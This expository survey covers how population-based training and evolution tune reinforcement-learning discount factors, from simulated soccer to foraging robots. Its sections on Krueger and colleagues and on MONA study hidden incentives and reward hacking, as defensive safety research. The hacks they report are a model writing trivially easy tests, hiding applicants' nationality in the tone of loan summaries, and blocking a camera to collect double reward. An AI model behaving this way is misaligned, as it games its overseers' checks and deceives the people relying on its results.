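Agent57 could only choose among discount factors that its designers had listed before training. Population-based training (PBT) copies what successful agents have learned and keeps varying their settings, so it can reach values that nobody listed. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used PBT to train simulated soccer players, and the population's discount factor rose during training.

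### How population-based training works

Each agent in the population has its own neural network and its own settings, which start at random values. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, every agent repeats four steps.

1. Train. The agent learns in the ordinary way, with its current settings, for 1 million to 10 million steps.
2. Compare. The program averages the agent's rewards over its last ten episodes and ranks it against the rest of the population.
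3. Copy. If the agent ranks in the bottom 20%, it discards its network and settings and takes those of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. Vary. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and the agent goes back to training.

Unlike meta-gradient methods, PBT doesn't require the derivative of the outer score, so designers can select for anything they can measure, such as matches won.

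A toy problem shows why copying the network matters. Two numbers start at 0.9, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares, so the best score is 1.2, with both numbers at zero. One agent's settings let it shrink only the first number, and the other's let it shrink only the second. Trained separately, each agent gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. If the weaker agent copies the stronger one after every four updates and then slightly varies its settings, the agents reach the best score. Most of the gain comes from the copying, which lets one agent continue where the other left off.

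Jaderberg and colleagues found a similar pattern on 15 three-dimensional game levels. With 40 agents, PBT reached an average human-normalised score of 106%, compared with 93% for 40 agents that kept their random initial settings. Copying only networks or only settings helped less than copying both. PBT also did better than training with its final settings from the start, so part of the benefit came from changing the settings during training.

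These experiments did not tune γ. The closest setting they tuned was the unroll length, the number of steps an agent plays before each update, which also limits how far back the update can train the agent's memory. On a maze level where the agent had to remember the location of a goal, the population gradually increased this length, which is a different kind of horizon from the one γ sets.

### Two-a-side soccer

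Liu and colleagues built a soccer game with simulated physics, in which two teams of two play until one side scores or 45 seconds pass. The players have round bodies with two fixed arms. They can accelerate, turn and jump, and they kick the ball by spinning. Each player chooses an action every 0.05 seconds, so a full match lasts 900 steps. The next table converts some values of γ into match time.

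| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a goal 10 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 second | less than 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 5 seconds | 13% |
| 0.995 | 10 seconds | 37% |
| 0.999 | 50 seconds | 82% |

The population had 32 agents. The program drew four at random for each training match, so every agent played with and against many others. It tracked their strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which predicts agent A's win rate against agent B as

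1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Every 400 million frames of learning, the program compared each agent with another chosen at random. If the agent's expected win rate against the other was below 47%, it copied the other agent's network. A 47% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 21 points. A win against an equal opponent added only 0.05 points, so a gap this large reflected hundreds of matches and could not come from a few lucky goals.

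The rules for copying and mutating settings differed from those of Jaderberg and colleagues. The losing agent took over the winner's whole network, but for each setting it had a 50% chance of keeping its own value instead of the winner's. Each setting then had a 10% chance of mutating by about 20%. The program limited γ to valid values, but the paper does not state the limits or the range of starting values.

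Selection began after 2 billion frames, so each agent faced about 120 comparisons in a run of 50 billion frames. The outer score was the match result, with no discount for late goals.

### Which discount factors rose and which fell

Once selection began, the agents improved quickly. Over the rest of training, the discount factor rose, while the critic's learning rate and the bonus for varied play fell. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising discount factor as a growing focus on long-term return. They plot the rise but give no values in the text, so it isn't clear how many seconds longer the horizon became.

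Goals are rare when beginners play, so the researchers added two rewards that arrive at almost every step. One pays a player for running towards the ball, and the other pays for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. In most versions of the agent, a single γ applied to all rewards. In one group of versions, each type of reward had its own γ and its own critic output, and the agent maximised

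the sum over reward types of (weight × discounted total at that type's γ)

PBT tuned all the weights and discount factors. Liu and colleagues expected agents to do best with a long horizon for goals and a short one for the frequent rewards, which would also make the values easier to learn. The results partly matched this. The discount factors rose for scoring, conceding and moving the ball towards the goal. The discount factor for running to the ball fell quickly once the agents had learned basic movement.

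The discount factors of the two frequent rewards may have moved in opposite directions because of how the rewards are defined. A player earns reward for running towards the ball but loses nothing for running away. A far-sighted player could therefore earn more by staying at a distance so that it can keep running at the ball, whereas a short-sighted one would go and get it. The reward for moving the ball can't be exploited this way, because the player loses reward whenever the ball moves away from the goal. Over a long horizon, this reward adds up to roughly the ground gained, which is worth maximising. Liu and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and their experiments do not test it.

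A low γ also makes a frequent reward count for less overall, about a tenth as much at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.99. In agents with a single γ, selection reduced the weight on the reward for running to the ball, probably because chasing the ball had become a distraction. When that reward had its own γ, lowering that γ was another way to reduce the reward's influence. The γ may therefore have fallen only because the reward had become less useful, not because a short horizon suited it.

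### Faster learning, mixed final results

The researchers measured progress by average goal difference against three fixed teams. Because a match ends at the first goal, a difference of 0.2 means the percentage of matches an agent won was 20 points higher than the percentage it lost. The version with separate discount factors reached 0.2 after 15 billion steps, while the same agent with a single γ needed 35 billion. But the single-γ agent was stronger by the end of training.

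The three fixed teams beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. Team A won or drew 60% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71% against C, and C won or drew 65% against A. An agent's results against them therefore depend partly on which styles of play it handles well.

Separate discount factors looked better in a tournament of 50,000 matches among the best teams from five populations. The winner used them, but its single-γ counterpart, which had ended up stronger against the fixed teams, did not take part. Two other teams in the tournament differed only in whether they had separate discount factors. Both had a critic with memory and a policy without it, and the one with separate discount factors ranked higher.

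So separate discount factors probably sped up learning, but their effect on final strength is unclear. Agents with separate discount factors also had a separate critic output for each reward, which might help even if every output used the same γ. No experiment tested that possibility.

The agents' behaviour also became more far-sighted. Early in training, both players on a team crowded around the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became much more common. In a test of 100 short episodes, an agent had the ball with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to one side. After 5 billion steps of training, its team completed no passes when the teammate was on the left and 31 when the teammate was on the right. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56. A pass means giving up the ball now for a better chance later, but an agent could learn its value through more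 practice at a constant γ.

### Did selection raise γ because it helped?

Liu and colleagues compared populations with and without selection, and selection clearly helped. But selection copied networks and changed several settings at once, and they did not include a population that kept γ fixed while everything else evolved. The comparison therefore does not show how much the rise in γ contributed.

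A setting can also spread because the agents that have it are strong for other reasons. Suppose 8 of the 32 agents have γ = 0.995 and the other 24 have γ = 0.98, and the eight are stronger only because their networks had a lucky start. If eight weak agents copy them, about four of the copies will also take on γ = 0.995. The number of agents with the higher value then rises from 8 to about 12, even though γ had no effect on how well any agent played.

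The 50% rule limits this effect. The other four copies combine a strong network with γ = 0.98, which makes a high γ a weaker sign of a strong network from then on. In Jaderberg and colleagues' version, all eight copies would have started from γ = 0.995. Still, with only 32 agents, chance can shift the average γ a long way before such mixing counteracts the shift.

If chance were the main cause, γ should rise in some populations and fall in others. Liu and colleagues ran one experiment with three random seeds to see which settings evolved the same way each time, reasoning that selection has little effect on settings that don't affect performance. They report that the critic's learning rate and the bonus for varied play evolved consistently, but they do not mention γ. By this test, the evidence that γ mattered is weaker than the evidence for those two settings.

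The mutation rule could also have contributed, but the paper does not specify whether the program changed γ or 1 − γ by 20%. If it changed γ, a 20% decrease would take γ from 0.99 to 0.79 and cut the horizon from 100 steps to about 5. A 20% increase would exceed 1, so the program would have to set γ to its upper limit. Selection would then only need to remove agents with very short horizons for the average to climb towards the limit. If the program changed 1 − γ instead, the new γ would be 0.988 or 0.992, and this bias would mostly disappear.

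A simple control would give each agent a dummy setting that has no effect but mutates and spreads under the same rules as γ. If γ rose much further than the dummy setting in several populations, chance and the mutation rule would be poor explanations for the rise.

The results with separate discount factors are harder to attribute to chance, because γ rose for goals and fell for chasing the ball, which makes sense for the game. But this pattern appears to come from very few populations, and the researchers had predicted only part of it. It is more likely than not that selection favoured longer horizons for goals in this game, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

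### Other populations that tune γ

The same group later moved the game to humanoid bodies in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021). Each player had 56 controllable joint movements and chose an action every 0.03 seconds. The players first learned from motion-capture recordings to move like people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two-a-side matches. Each type of reward again had its own weight and γ, which PBT tuned.

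The outer score was again based on undiscounted match results. The researchers trained three separate populations of 16 players, each for 80 billion steps, which took six weeks. They describe the rewards for running to the ball and moving it towards the goal as deliberately myopic. These rewards make early learning easier but do not directly encourage teamwork.

The players' behaviour developed as it had in the simpler game. During roughly the first day of training, they learned to run, get up after falls and chase the ball, but teammates still got in each other's way. Later, one player usually went for the ball while the other often ran upfield to receive a pass. By the end of training, about 40% of passes travelled more than 10 metres. Their critics also learned to predict a better chance of scoring when the ball moved towards a teammate.

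This is good evidence that selection on match results, combined with ordinary learning, can produce agents that look several seconds ahead. But as in the simpler game, it doesn't show that the discount factors rose, because better movement skills alone make a pass more likely to succeed. The case for a rising γ therefore depends on the 2019 experiments.

*SINDy-RL* (2024), which trains agents partly in a learned model of their environment, also let PBT choose γ. In one experiment, a population of 20 agents learned to control a simulated swimmer, with γ among the settings that PBT could change. The options were 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 1, so the horizon could range from 10 steps to no limit. The program compared the agents every 200,000 steps, and those in the bottom quarter copied agents in the top quarter. Their new settings were either random draws from the original options or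 variations on the copied agent's settings.

PBT does not always evolve γ. Krueger and colleagues, for example, used it on agents whose γ stayed at zero. The most detailed studies of how PBT selects between early and late gains tuned settings other than γ.

### Why PBT tends to prefer quick gains

PBT selects agents only on the progress they show before the next comparison, so an agent that improves slowly at first may have its network replaced before its strengths appear. Natural selection can favor early gains in a similar way.

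Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured how much this preference reduces accuracy in image recognition. They used PBT to tune the learning rates of 50 networks learning to classify photographs. Lowering the learning rate usually raises accuracy at once, but a network that keeps a high rate for longer ends up more accurate. A good hand-set schedule does not lower the rate until the network has seen all the photographs 30 times. PBT compared the networks about every two passes through the photographs and lowered the rate from the start.

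The researchers then trained new networks with the schedules each method had found. Networks trained with PBT's schedule reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-set schedule and 76.5% for the schedule from FIRE PBT, the researchers' own method.

FIRE PBT divides the population into groups. The first group works like ordinary PBT and selects for current accuracy. A second group selects for networks that will improve quickly when they train with the first group's settings. To test a network from the second group, the program copies it, gives the copy the settings of the best agent in the first group, and trains it for a while. It then compares the copies' learning curves from the point where they had the same accuracy.

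For example, suppose two copies reach 60% accuracy, one early and one late. Over the next few thousand steps, the first improves to 63% and the second to 66%. The program rates the second copy's original higher, even if that original was less accurate when the test began. If a copy clearly overtakes the agent whose settings it borrowed, that agent adopts the copy's network. A network can therefore train at a high learning rate in the second group and then finish at a low rate in the first group.

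FIRE PBT assumes that when two networks perform equally well under similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. This worked for photographs and for two simulated walking robots. On the robots, FIRE PBT tuned the learning rate and a limit on how fast the policy could change, and it learned faster and reached higher rewards than ordinary PBT.

### Longer and shorter selection intervals

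In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) studied the selection interval directly. They trained populations of 32 agents on simulated walking and running tasks, tuning the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions. Ordinary PBT compared the agents every million steps. In a random search, 32 agents kept their initial settings and never copied each other. The table shows the best agent's reward, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

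| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | Multiple-Frequencies PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
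| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT was ahead of random search or nearly level with it on four of the five tasks after 50 million steps, but had fallen behind on four by a billion steps. On Walker2D, PBT's reward barely changed over the last 950 million steps, while random search's more than doubled.

Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the population converges on settings that bring quick improvement but prevent further exploration, such as a low learning rate. The other is that repeated copying makes the agents too similar, so the population gets stuck on the same mediocre solution. On the Humanoid task, for example, a population can settle on running on one leg, because any agent that tries something else falls over and scores badly at first.

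To separate the effects of copying networks and tuning settings, the researchers kept all settings fixed and let PBT copy only networks. On some tasks PBT still did worse than agents that trained independently, so copying alone can do harm. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying networks helped, but the results got worse when PBT also tuned the settings, so the choice of settings was the problem on those two tasks.

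A longer interval between comparisons helped ordinary PBT. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, and most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search. But when comparisons are rare, poor agents survive longer and settings adapt more slowly.

Multiple-Frequencies PBT therefore uses four groups of eight agents, with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. A weak agent in a faster group can copy both the network and the settings of a better agent in a slower group. An agent in a slower group copies only the network from a faster group and takes its settings from the best agent in its own group. This keeps settings that bring only quick gains out of the slower groups. Results were worse when settings could pass in both directions.

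### What this could mean for γ

Neither of these studies tuned γ, so their relevance to discount factors is an inference. A low γ can speed up early learning, much as a low learning rate quickly improves a network. A population with a short selection interval might therefore keep γ too low for too long.

The soccer results do not rule this out. Selection started only after 2 billion frames, when the agents had probably passed the stage at which a low γ helps most. The selection interval was then 0.8% of a 50-billion-frame run. This is longer than the 0.1% at which ordinary PBT did badly in Doulazmi and colleagues' billion-step runs, but shorter than the 2.5% that did best on HalfCheetah. Without populations that used other intervals, we can't tell whether the soccer agents raised γ as early or as far as they should have.

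Selecting the γ that works best over the next interval favors quick gains, but it can still raise γ step by step if the most useful value increases as agents gain experience. The increases may come too late, because this selection doesn't account for benefits that take longer than one interval to appear.

Short intervals may also discourage any change in γ, upward or downward. A copied critic has learned values for the old γ, so an agent with a new γ could play worse until its critic adjusts. With a short interval, the population might reject a better γ before its benefits appear. After a replacement, agents trained for 400 million frames before the soccer program compared them again or let others copy them, which was probably enough time for their critics to adapt.

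## Agents with a discount factor of zero that learn to invest in the future

The soccer players became more far-sighted as their discount factors rose, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in behaviour came from γ. Krueger and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing γ at 0, so each agent learned only from the reward for its current move. Under population-based training, many of these agents still learned to give up some immediate reward for a larger gain at the next step.

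### A game against the agent's own last move

The test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the agent's own previous move, which it cannot see, takes the place of the other player's move. The table shows the reward for each combination of previous and current moves.

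| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 off the next one. An agent that cooperates with probability p therefore receives an average reward of (p − 1)/2 per step, which rises steadily from −1/2 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates. Cooperating gives up 1/2 now for a gain of 1 at the next step, which is worth γ after discounting, so an agent should cooperate if γ is above 1/2 and always defect if γ = 0.

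Each agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a learning method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Without an outer loop, agents almost never learned to cooperate.

### Cooperation under population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, which tuned only the learning rate. The outer score was the reward at the last step of each interval, and γ stayed at 0. Many agents now cooperated more than they defected, especially in large populations with short selection intervals.

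Krueger and colleagues expected population size to matter because a large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent that PBT can copy. With their random starting policies, about 1.4% of agents start out cooperating at least 90% of the time. The chance of having at least one such agent is 13% in a population of 10 and 76% in a population of 100. A population of 1,000 has about 14 of them on average.

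Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy these agents. They also leave the inner loop less time to undo the cooperation, since REINFORCE steadily pushes every agent towards defecting. If an agent updates after every move, a learning rate of 1, the highest starting value in the experiment, lowers its probability of cooperating from 50% to 27% in about nine moves on average. At 0.01, the lowest starting value, the same drop takes about 870 moves. PBT may therefore have favoured low learning rates, which slow the inner loop's changes to a copied policy, but Krueger and colleagues do not report how the learning rates evolved.

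The agents acted with more foresight than γ = 0 implies. However, the game tests a delay of only one step, so it does not show that selection could produce the same patience if the payoff came hundreds of steps later, when many other moves would also have affected the score.

In a companion test, the effect also appeared outside reinforcement learning. A program must predict two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Predicting more than 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error and reduces the next one. Programs given ordinary training did not do this, but programs trained by PBT with a large population often did.

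### Selection over several steps

One explanation is that the outer loop rewards agents for results over a longer period than the inner loop does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE. This loop adjusted the policy to increase the total reward over the last T steps, where T is the selection interval.

Over T steps, an agent that always cooperates loses 1/2 at each step compared with one that always defects, and gains 1 at every step except the first. Its net advantage is

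(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1

At T = 1, cooperating is behind by 1/2 point because the benefit arrives after the interval has ended. At T = 2 the two policies tie, and at T = 10 cooperating is ahead by 4 points. Consistent with this calculation, agents in the experiment learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1. An outer loop can therefore make a fully myopic learner more far-sighted by adding up its rewards over several steps.

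This cannot explain all the PBT results, because PBT produced cooperation even at T = 1. At that interval, PBT compares agents after every move, so the outer score covers no more time than the inner loop.

### Cooperation without any measure of its effect

PBT can also favour cooperation because an agent's current policy is correlated with its previous move. An agent that usually cooperates probably cooperated on its last move, so it is receiving the benefit when PBT compares it with the other agents.

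Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and PBT replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy also earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2.

Under the same rules, defection never spreads beyond two agents. PBT copies the successful defector over the failing one, which changes nothing, and one step later both earn −1/2. The cooperators still earn 0, so PBT replaces both defectors with cooperators, one after the other. Cooperation is harder to start, because a lone agent that switches to cooperating among defectors earns −1 and PBT replaces it immediately. Having some cooperators at the start helps, and this is more likely in a large population.

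Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop to check whether this kind of correlation is enough by itself. Q-learning keeps a value estimate for each action, which at γ = 0 is the average reward that has followed that action. The agent acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate.

If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. An occasional random defection after cooperating earns 1/2 and raises the agent's estimate of the reward for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row and earns −1/2 each time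 after the first. This lowers the estimate, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

In three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including these five, ten agents mostly cooperated and the rest learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

These results depended on a favourable start. The researchers set the first "previous move" to cooperation and gave the agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. The test shows that correlation alone can keep a myopic agent cooperating, but it does not suggest that this is common.

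The Q-learning agents accepted an immediate loss that led to a larger gain one step later, even though they never estimated that gain. Patient behaviour therefore does not prove that an agent predicts or values the future.

### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article to show at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

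The recommender's choices also change its audience. Users become more interested in the kind of article at the top of the page, and they become more likely to return if that article matches their interests. A recommender can therefore become more accurate because it predicts users better or because its audience has become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a program causes in its own future data.

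They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, both with and without PBT. Each recommender had its own simulated users. PBT compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and copied networks. It did not tune any settings, so the copying alone must have caused any difference between the runs with and without PBT.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Better predictions could have caused some of this change, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. PBT changed the audience more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can benefit from changing their users.

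This comparison does not fully separate the two causes. As users become more alike, they become easier to predict, so a recommender can reach a given accuracy partly because its audience has already changed. The result also held only if the types of user were about equally common at first and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The model shows how selection could speed up a change in an audience, but not how large the effect would be for a real service.

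### Rotating agents among environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of investing in the future with a method they call context swapping. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were agents and moved each agent to the next copy after every step.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the next agent to arrive at that copy of the environment gains 1. PBT ranks the agents against each other, so cooperating helps a competitor. If there are more agents than steps in the selection interval, no agent returns to the same copy before the next comparison.

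Context swapping reduced cooperation under PBT almost to the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped all 30 Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation, because an agent's current move no longer revealed the previous move in the environment it had just entered.

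Context swapping, which rotates the recommenders among separate groups of users, failed in the news service. With PBT, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far the users changed, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because each group of users develops differently. A recommender that has learned about one group may make poor predictions about another.

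A real service also could not make identical copies of its users. It could rotate recommenders among separate groups of users instead, but the method assumes that what happens in one copy does not affect the others, and people in different groups talk to each other and read the same news.

### Why Krueger and colleagues see a safety problem

Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure because they wanted the agents to ignore the future. A designer might want the same from a recommender, because one that maximizes only its chance of getting the next click gains nothing from changing what its users will want next month.

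An incentive is hidden if an action would improve the score but the learning method does not lead the agent to take it. Designers may unknowingly rely on such an incentive staying hidden. In these tests, adding an outer loop to find a better learning rate was enough to change what the agents did, even though it looks like a harmless technical change and leaves the reward and γ as they were.

A performance measure therefore sets a goal but not the acceptable ways to reach it, and the choice of learning method partly determines which ways a system uses. Krueger and colleagues worry about systems that influence the people who rate them, or that raise the price of an asset by publicly predicting that it will rise. Writing a penalty for every unwanted strategy is impractical, so they see controlling a system's incentives as a useful addition to better reward functions.

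As of late 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the population experiments, although code for repeating part of the prisoner's dilemma test is public. The arithmetic of the game makes the main result easy to believe, but these tests don't show how often the effect occurs in large systems.

### Training myopically on purpose

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also uses myopia as a safety measure. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Some reward hacks take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence.

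MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent with γ = 0 and adds a second reward, approval, for how useful an overseer expects the action to be later on. The agent chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

An agent with a discount factor of zero can still learn a long plan if the overseer recognises how each step helps. But later rewards do not strengthen earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful. As with the cooperating agents, its behaviour can serve longer-term goals than γ accounts for, but here the foresight is supposed to come from the overseer's judgement.

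Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made the second step trivial. This model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. The only difference in training was whether the reward for the code also trained the test-writing step.

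The second task was to judge invented loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The MONA model did not do this and scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

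In the third task, an agent on a small grid was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when a box went in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both and collect two rewards, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the grid task using data from neural-network agents that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures confirm the original contrast, but they come from the original training runs, not an independent replication.

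### Where the foresight comes from

MONA's results depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the grid task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task properly. When they added errors to the approval, the agent sometimes had to plan over more steps to do the task at all, which made it more likely to find the hack.

Heath tried a more realistic kind of approval, given by models that had learned to predict good and bad outcomes. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the agent had barely learned to push a box and so had little chance to learn to block the camera.

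The hacking can return when approval depends on actual results. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained again covertly encoded the applicant's nationality in its summaries, because this information led the copy to better decisions. The training was still myopic, but the approval now included a later consequence that no overseer had judged.

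Filan (2025), who interviewed MONA's co-developer David Lindner for a podcast, doubted that myopia alone explained the result on the programming task. If the grader scores only the correctness of the tests, easy tests earn as much as thorough ones and may be simpler to write. Lindner replied that the untrained model would probably not tend to write easy tests and that nothing in the training would push it towards them. He also thought the grader, another language model, had probably given some credit for thoroughness. The group had not tested a grader that judged correctness alone.

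Filan also raised an older objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an agent could win approval by making a bad plan look promising, because an overseer decides what to approve by imagining what will follow. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. They claim only that it has no incentive to act now to increase later rewards or approvals.

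They prove this claim for a single agent choosing a single action. They also warn that it does not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may happen to take the first step of a hack because that step brings an immediate reward. Planning further ahead does not always raise the total reward. In one of their examples, an agent that considers only the next reward gets a total of 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

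### What an outer loop could do to MONA

The proof does not cover an outer loop that compares whole agents. In their language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues chose settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them to maximise any particular measure. Their results therefore do not show whether MONA would remain safe under strong selection.

Suppose a developer trained a population of MONA agents on the programming task and repeatedly copied those with the highest total reward. An agent that happened to write easy tests would score higher on its code, so the outer loop would copy it, even though no agent's own training rewarded easy tests for raising that later score. Agents that wrote thorough tests might still earn more in total if the grader gave those tests enough extra credit. But if the grader rated easy and thorough tests equally, as in Filan's example, even weak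 selection could favor easy tests.

Selecting agents by approval instead of results would only partly help. If the outer loop scored agents by their total approval over an episode, it could favour those whose early actions made the overseer easier to please later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outer loop used the same rewards as the inner loop, and summing them over several steps was enough to produce cooperation.

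This inference combines two separate lines of research, and neither group tested the combination. The danger should also depend on the amount of selection. A developer who picks the best of three finished agents is also running an outer loop, but one that compares very few candidates, and only once. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, the effect was strongest when PBT compared large populations often and the copies kept training between comparisons.

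## Robots and simulated animals that evolve their learning settings

In the populations described so far, a program scored the agents and decided which ones to copy. Nobody scores animals, which pass on the genes that shape how they learn only if they reproduce. Kenji Doya of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) and his colleagues have built robots and simulations that come closer to these conditions, but they reported what happened to γ in only a few of their experiments.

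Doya's interest in γ is partly biological. In 2002 he proposed that serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, regulates how far ahead an animal looks when deciding. OIST's *FY2012 Annual Report* describes tests of this idea. Rats failed more often to wait for delayed rewards when a drug suppressed their serotonin neurons, and mice waited longer when researchers activated those neurons with light. If brain chemistry sets an animal's discount factor, genes can influence it and natural selection can act on it.

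### Foraging robots and their genes

Much of this work used the Cyber Rodent, a two-wheeled robot 22 centimetres long with a camera and a magnetic jaw. It recharges by finding battery packs and latching onto them, and it can exchange "genes" with another robot through an infrared port. Elfwing (2007) explains in *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* that the group had only four of these robots, so most of the evolution took place in a simulator.

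The genes are numbers that control how a robot learns. A genetic algorithm tests many sets of genes, copies the more successful sets and varies the copies. Each new robot starts learning from scratch, but in PBT, a later, related method, a copy also inherits a trained network. A discount factor therefore can't spread just because its agent happened to have a good network, as it could in the soccer population. It can still spread because other genes in the same set are good.

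An early experiment by Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003) set robots to forage while the number of battery packs changed. According to Elfwing, the settings that evolved were the learning rate α and the temperature τ, so this experiment gives no evolved γ. The temperature controls how randomly a robot acts. The probability of choosing an action with estimated value Q is proportional to

e^(Q/τ)

The robot chooses almost at random when τ is high, and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate when τ is near zero.

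The formula also shows why good settings depend on one another. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 after ten steps and another leads to nothing. With τ = 0.5, a robot that has learned the correct values picks the better action 67% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 86% of the time at γ = 0.99. Keeping γ at 0.9 and lowering τ to about 0.19 would also give 86%. If γ and τ evolve together, γ may therefore rise only because the robots needed to act less randomly, which a lower τ could also have achieved.

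### Extra rewards that bring the future closer

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, evolved learning settings together with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. Each state has a number called its potential, and each step earns

γ × (potential of the new state) − (potential of the old state)

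Suppose γ is 0.9 and a battery is worth 1 to a robot one step away from it. The battery is worth 0.39 when the robot is ten steps away. If the potentials equal these values, a step towards the battery from there earns an extra reward of 0, and a step away earns about −0.07. The robot can then learn from a single step which way to go, before it reaches the battery.

These rewards speed up learning but do not change which policy is best for a given γ. Over a run that ends at a potential of zero, their discounted sum is minus the potential of the starting state, whatever route the robot takes. Shaping therefore can't make a robot with a low γ prefer a large, distant battery to a small one nearby, so there is still selection pressure on γ.

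The two tasks were foraging with the Cyber Rodent and driving in mountain-car, a standard test in which a weak car must back away from its goal to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Elfwing's thesis, which includes an earlier version of the study, reports that the best evolved solution for mountain-car improved early performance more than tenfold and reached a reliable policy more than 60 times as fast. On the foraging task, a real robot with the evolved settings learned about as well as the simulated one.

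Elfwing names γ among the settings that matter and describes giving each setting its own gene, but his summary of the results doesn't report an evolved value for γ. It reports that the robots soon evolved to take the action with the highest estimate almost every time, and that λ became small. λ controls how far back along the robot's path each correction to its estimates spreads. The correction is multiplied by γλ at each step back, so at γ = 0.99 it spreads about nine steps when λ = 0.9 but little more than one when λ = 0.2. Good shaping rewards give feedback at every step, so corrections don't need to spread far. A small λ doesn't imply a short horizon, because γ still determines how much later rewards count.

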